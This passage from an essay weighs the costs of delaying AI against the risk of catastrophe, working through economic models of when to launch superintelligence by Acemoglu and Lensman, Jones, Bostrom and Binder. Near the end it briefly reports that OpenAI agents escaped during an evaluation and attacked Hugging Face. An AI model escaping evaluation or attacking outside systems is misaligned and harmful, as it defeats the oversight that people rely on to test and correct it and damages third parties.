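Opponents also argued that there were cheaper remedies, such as vitamin A capsules and a more varied diet. Wesseler and Zilberman reply that these had been available for years without solving the problem. Their estimate partly accounts for these alternatives because it starts from the harm that remained despite them. But a government that rejected Golden Rice could have spent more on capsules, and the delay would not have harmed any child it protected that way.

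Wesseler and Zilberman also inferred from the delay what the Indian government must have feared. They assumed that the fears had a 50% chance of proving groundless and that finding out would take ten years on average. Using Arrow and Fisher's option-value method, they calculated that delay made sense only if the government put the hidden costs of the rice at $1.7 billion or more, about 85 times the cost of introducing it. They treat this as a measure of the opposition's economic power. The inference is doubtful, because a government with no usable variety to approve may delay without fearing anything.

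Even 250,000 years of healthy life is a lot to lose for this precaution. If the rice had proved harmful, officials could have withdrawn the seed, though some of its genes might have remained in other rice. Acting then would have worked nearly as well as acting early, so there was little reason to restrict the crop before any harm appeared. The Philippine ruling illustrates Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle, since it leaves children exposed to vitamin A deficiency, a proven harm, to protect them from an unproven one.

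### The same argument about AI

Opponents of the 2026 bills against superintelligence make a similar argument on a larger scale. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, for example, argues that delaying AI delays cures and so causes more deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year.

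Anyone who treats that total as the number of deaths a year's delay would cause makes Lomborg's mistake, because it includes people whom superintelligence would not save. The objections about Golden Rice apply too. A law is responsible only for the delay it adds beyond that caused by technical obstacles, and only for deaths that other treatments, including those developed with weaker AI, would not have prevented. The toll could still be enormous. If superintelligence prevented one death in ten, a year's delay would cause about 6 million deaths.

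Economists and philosophers have modeled how to weigh such losses against the risk of catastrophe. They reach very different answers, mostly because they make different assumptions about what AI would do for people and what people would learn by waiting.

### Slow adoption while people learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that speeds up economic growth but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the industries that use the technology cannot give it up. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Adopting the technology gradually lets them get some of the gains while they learn how likely a disaster is.

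In the model's main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. If none has appeared after 20 years, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The harm would be one to five times what the affected industries produce, and half of those industries could not switch back. The economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the technology if it raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

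In the model, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, but only if a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good. One reason is that the possible damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-improving technology could do more harm. The other is that when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them. When the possible damage is small, faster growth favours faster adoption.

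Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A government could improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk had fallen.

The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if people learn from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because they discover problems sooner. That is a good argument about harms people can discover and correct, such as biased hiring software, but a bad one about a system nobody could control, because people would discover the problem too late to correct it.

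Neither argument addresses ITIF's main point. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, AI raises output and a disaster destroys it, but the model does not include people being cured by AI.

### How much risk a cure is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, does include deaths. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about six times what a person spends in a year. Using the AI is worthwhile while that multiple is below the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10. The multiple rises as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10. If the risk is 2% a year, the limit is 5, which the multiple already exceeds, so they should not start.

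How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Many economists instead assume that wellbeing has a ceiling, however rich people become. Under a standard version of that assumption, people should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%.

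Longer life is a much stronger reason to take risks than greater wealth. In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. With the ceiling on wellbeing, people should accept a risk of up to 5% in return for 10% growth, and only 7% even for infinite wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%. Extinction and ordinary death both shorten lives, so a reduction in one offsets an increase in the other.

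ITIF is therefore right to stress medicine, because wealth alone justifies very little risk. But the 29% depends on doubling the human lifespan, and better treatments for a few diseases would justify far less risk. Jones also compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. He acknowledges that waiting until AI is safer might be better than either.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom asks how long people should wait to launch superintelligence. He compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without it. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence cured ageing, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were now or never, launching it would raise their life expectancy for any chance of extinction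 x below 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 would be greater than 40.

To find the best time to launch, suppose that the chance of extinction is 20% today and that safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, to 18%, then 16.2% and so on. The formula needs four numbers:

- p₀ = 0.2, the risk today.
- m₀ = 1/40 = 0.025, the yearly death rate without superintelligence.
- m₁ = 1/1,400 = 0.0007, the yearly death rate after a successful launch.
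- r = −ln(0.9) = 0.105, the rate at which the risk falls.

If the launch is t years away, a person alive today can expect to live another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁ years.

The first part is the time the person expects to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the best wait:

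t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)] = (1/0.105) × ln(0.0261/0.0243) = 0.67 years, or eight months.

| Wait | Chance of extinction at launch | Expected remaining life of people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years |
| 8 months | 19% | 1,121 years |
| 5 years | 12% | 1,094 years |
| 20 years | 2% | 844 years |
| For ever | No launch | 40 years |

The first three rows are very close. Waiting five years would reduce the expected lifespan of people alive today by about 2% and cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 12%. On these numbers, the twenty-year wait that Tegmark would accept would reduce their expected lifespan by a quarter, because 39% of them would die before it ended.

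The best wait depends heavily on today's risk and on how fast safety research reduces it:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31, apparently a copying error, since his formula gives 31.4.

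When safety research is slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk, so under the formula, launching is the better choice even at a 50% risk of killing everyone. Most people would refuse that gamble. They may reject the premise that 1,400 years of life is worth 35 times as much as 40 years, or the premise that only people alive today matter.

Bostrom tests the first premise. In the example with a 20% risk, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, people should launch at once. If each extra year of life is also worth less than the one before, they should wait about a year.

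The number of years superintelligence would add to people's lives matters more. By the same formula, if it added 60 years instead of 1,400, the best wait would be almost 11 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on a prediction that superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing, which is a much stronger claim than that it would help to cure diseases.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. Under that assumption, he often finds it best to develop superintelligence quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. This works only if researchers can study the system without losing control of it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during an evaluation, the stage at which Bostrom would pause.

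He does not treat the results as a policy recommendation, and he warns that a badly designed pause could drive research underground or become permanent. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### If future people count

Bostrom set aside future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Including them makes the best wait much longer. Suppose that their lives together are worth as much as the 1,400 years that each person alive today stands to gain, and that they lose nothing by a delay. In the example with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait then rises from eight months to seven years. If their lives are worth ten times as much, which is a modest figure if humanity could survive for millions of years, it rises to 28 years.

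The best wait would not grow without limit, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021) weighs that background danger against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If humanity's survival were all that mattered and other dangers had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the best wait in the same example would be 29 years, by which time the risk from AI would be just under 1%. If the background danger were greater, people should launch sooner and accept more risk from AI. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent.

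Jones gets a very different result when he gives the future more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate. The acceptable risk of extinction then rises above 90%, because every future generation would live longer too. But this calculation again compares AI now with no AI ever. If people can wait for a safer version, later generations can still live longer and lose almost nothing from the delay.

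So people who agree about the danger may still disagree about delay because they differ on whose interests count. Bostrom points out that even among people alive today, the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch of advanced AI than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait.

### Whether narrower AI would be enough

Tegmark answers the argument about cures by saying that narrow AI tools can provide most of the benefits without superintelligence. His example of programs that predict protein shapes is strong, since their developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

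If he is right, waiting becomes more attractive even to people alive today, because narrow tools would keep more of them alive in the meantime. If such tools halved the death rate, the best wait in the main example would rise from eight months to six and a half years. Bostrom accepts this, writing that if people became confident of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence.

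The evidence from medicine supports Tegmark only in part. In June 2025 Microsoft AI reported in "The Path to Medical Superintelligence" that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had solved 85.5% of a set of very hard cases, compared with about 20% for physicians, who had to work without reference materials. Despite the title, this medical benefit came from AI well short of superintelligence. But MAI-DxO worked by directing general-purpose language models, so it is not clearly a narrow tool. Those models also write software and answer everyday questions, so a rule that allowed only single-purpose tools would have forbidden them.

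This evidence better fits a weaker version of Tegmark's claim, closer to Aguirre's, that systems short of superintelligence, including general ones, can provide most of the benefits. A ban based on that claim would have to leave such systems legal. The American bill, read literally, would not leave them legal, because it forbids systems with abilities that the leading models already have.

A high score on test cases does not show that AI has made people live longer. A new drug has to go through years of trials and then reach patients around the world, so Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, which is a problem for Tegmark's claim. But trials would also slow the cures that superintelligence discovered, unless it could predict a drug's effects so well that regulators let companies skip trials. The hormone trials would give regulators good reason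 not to allow this.
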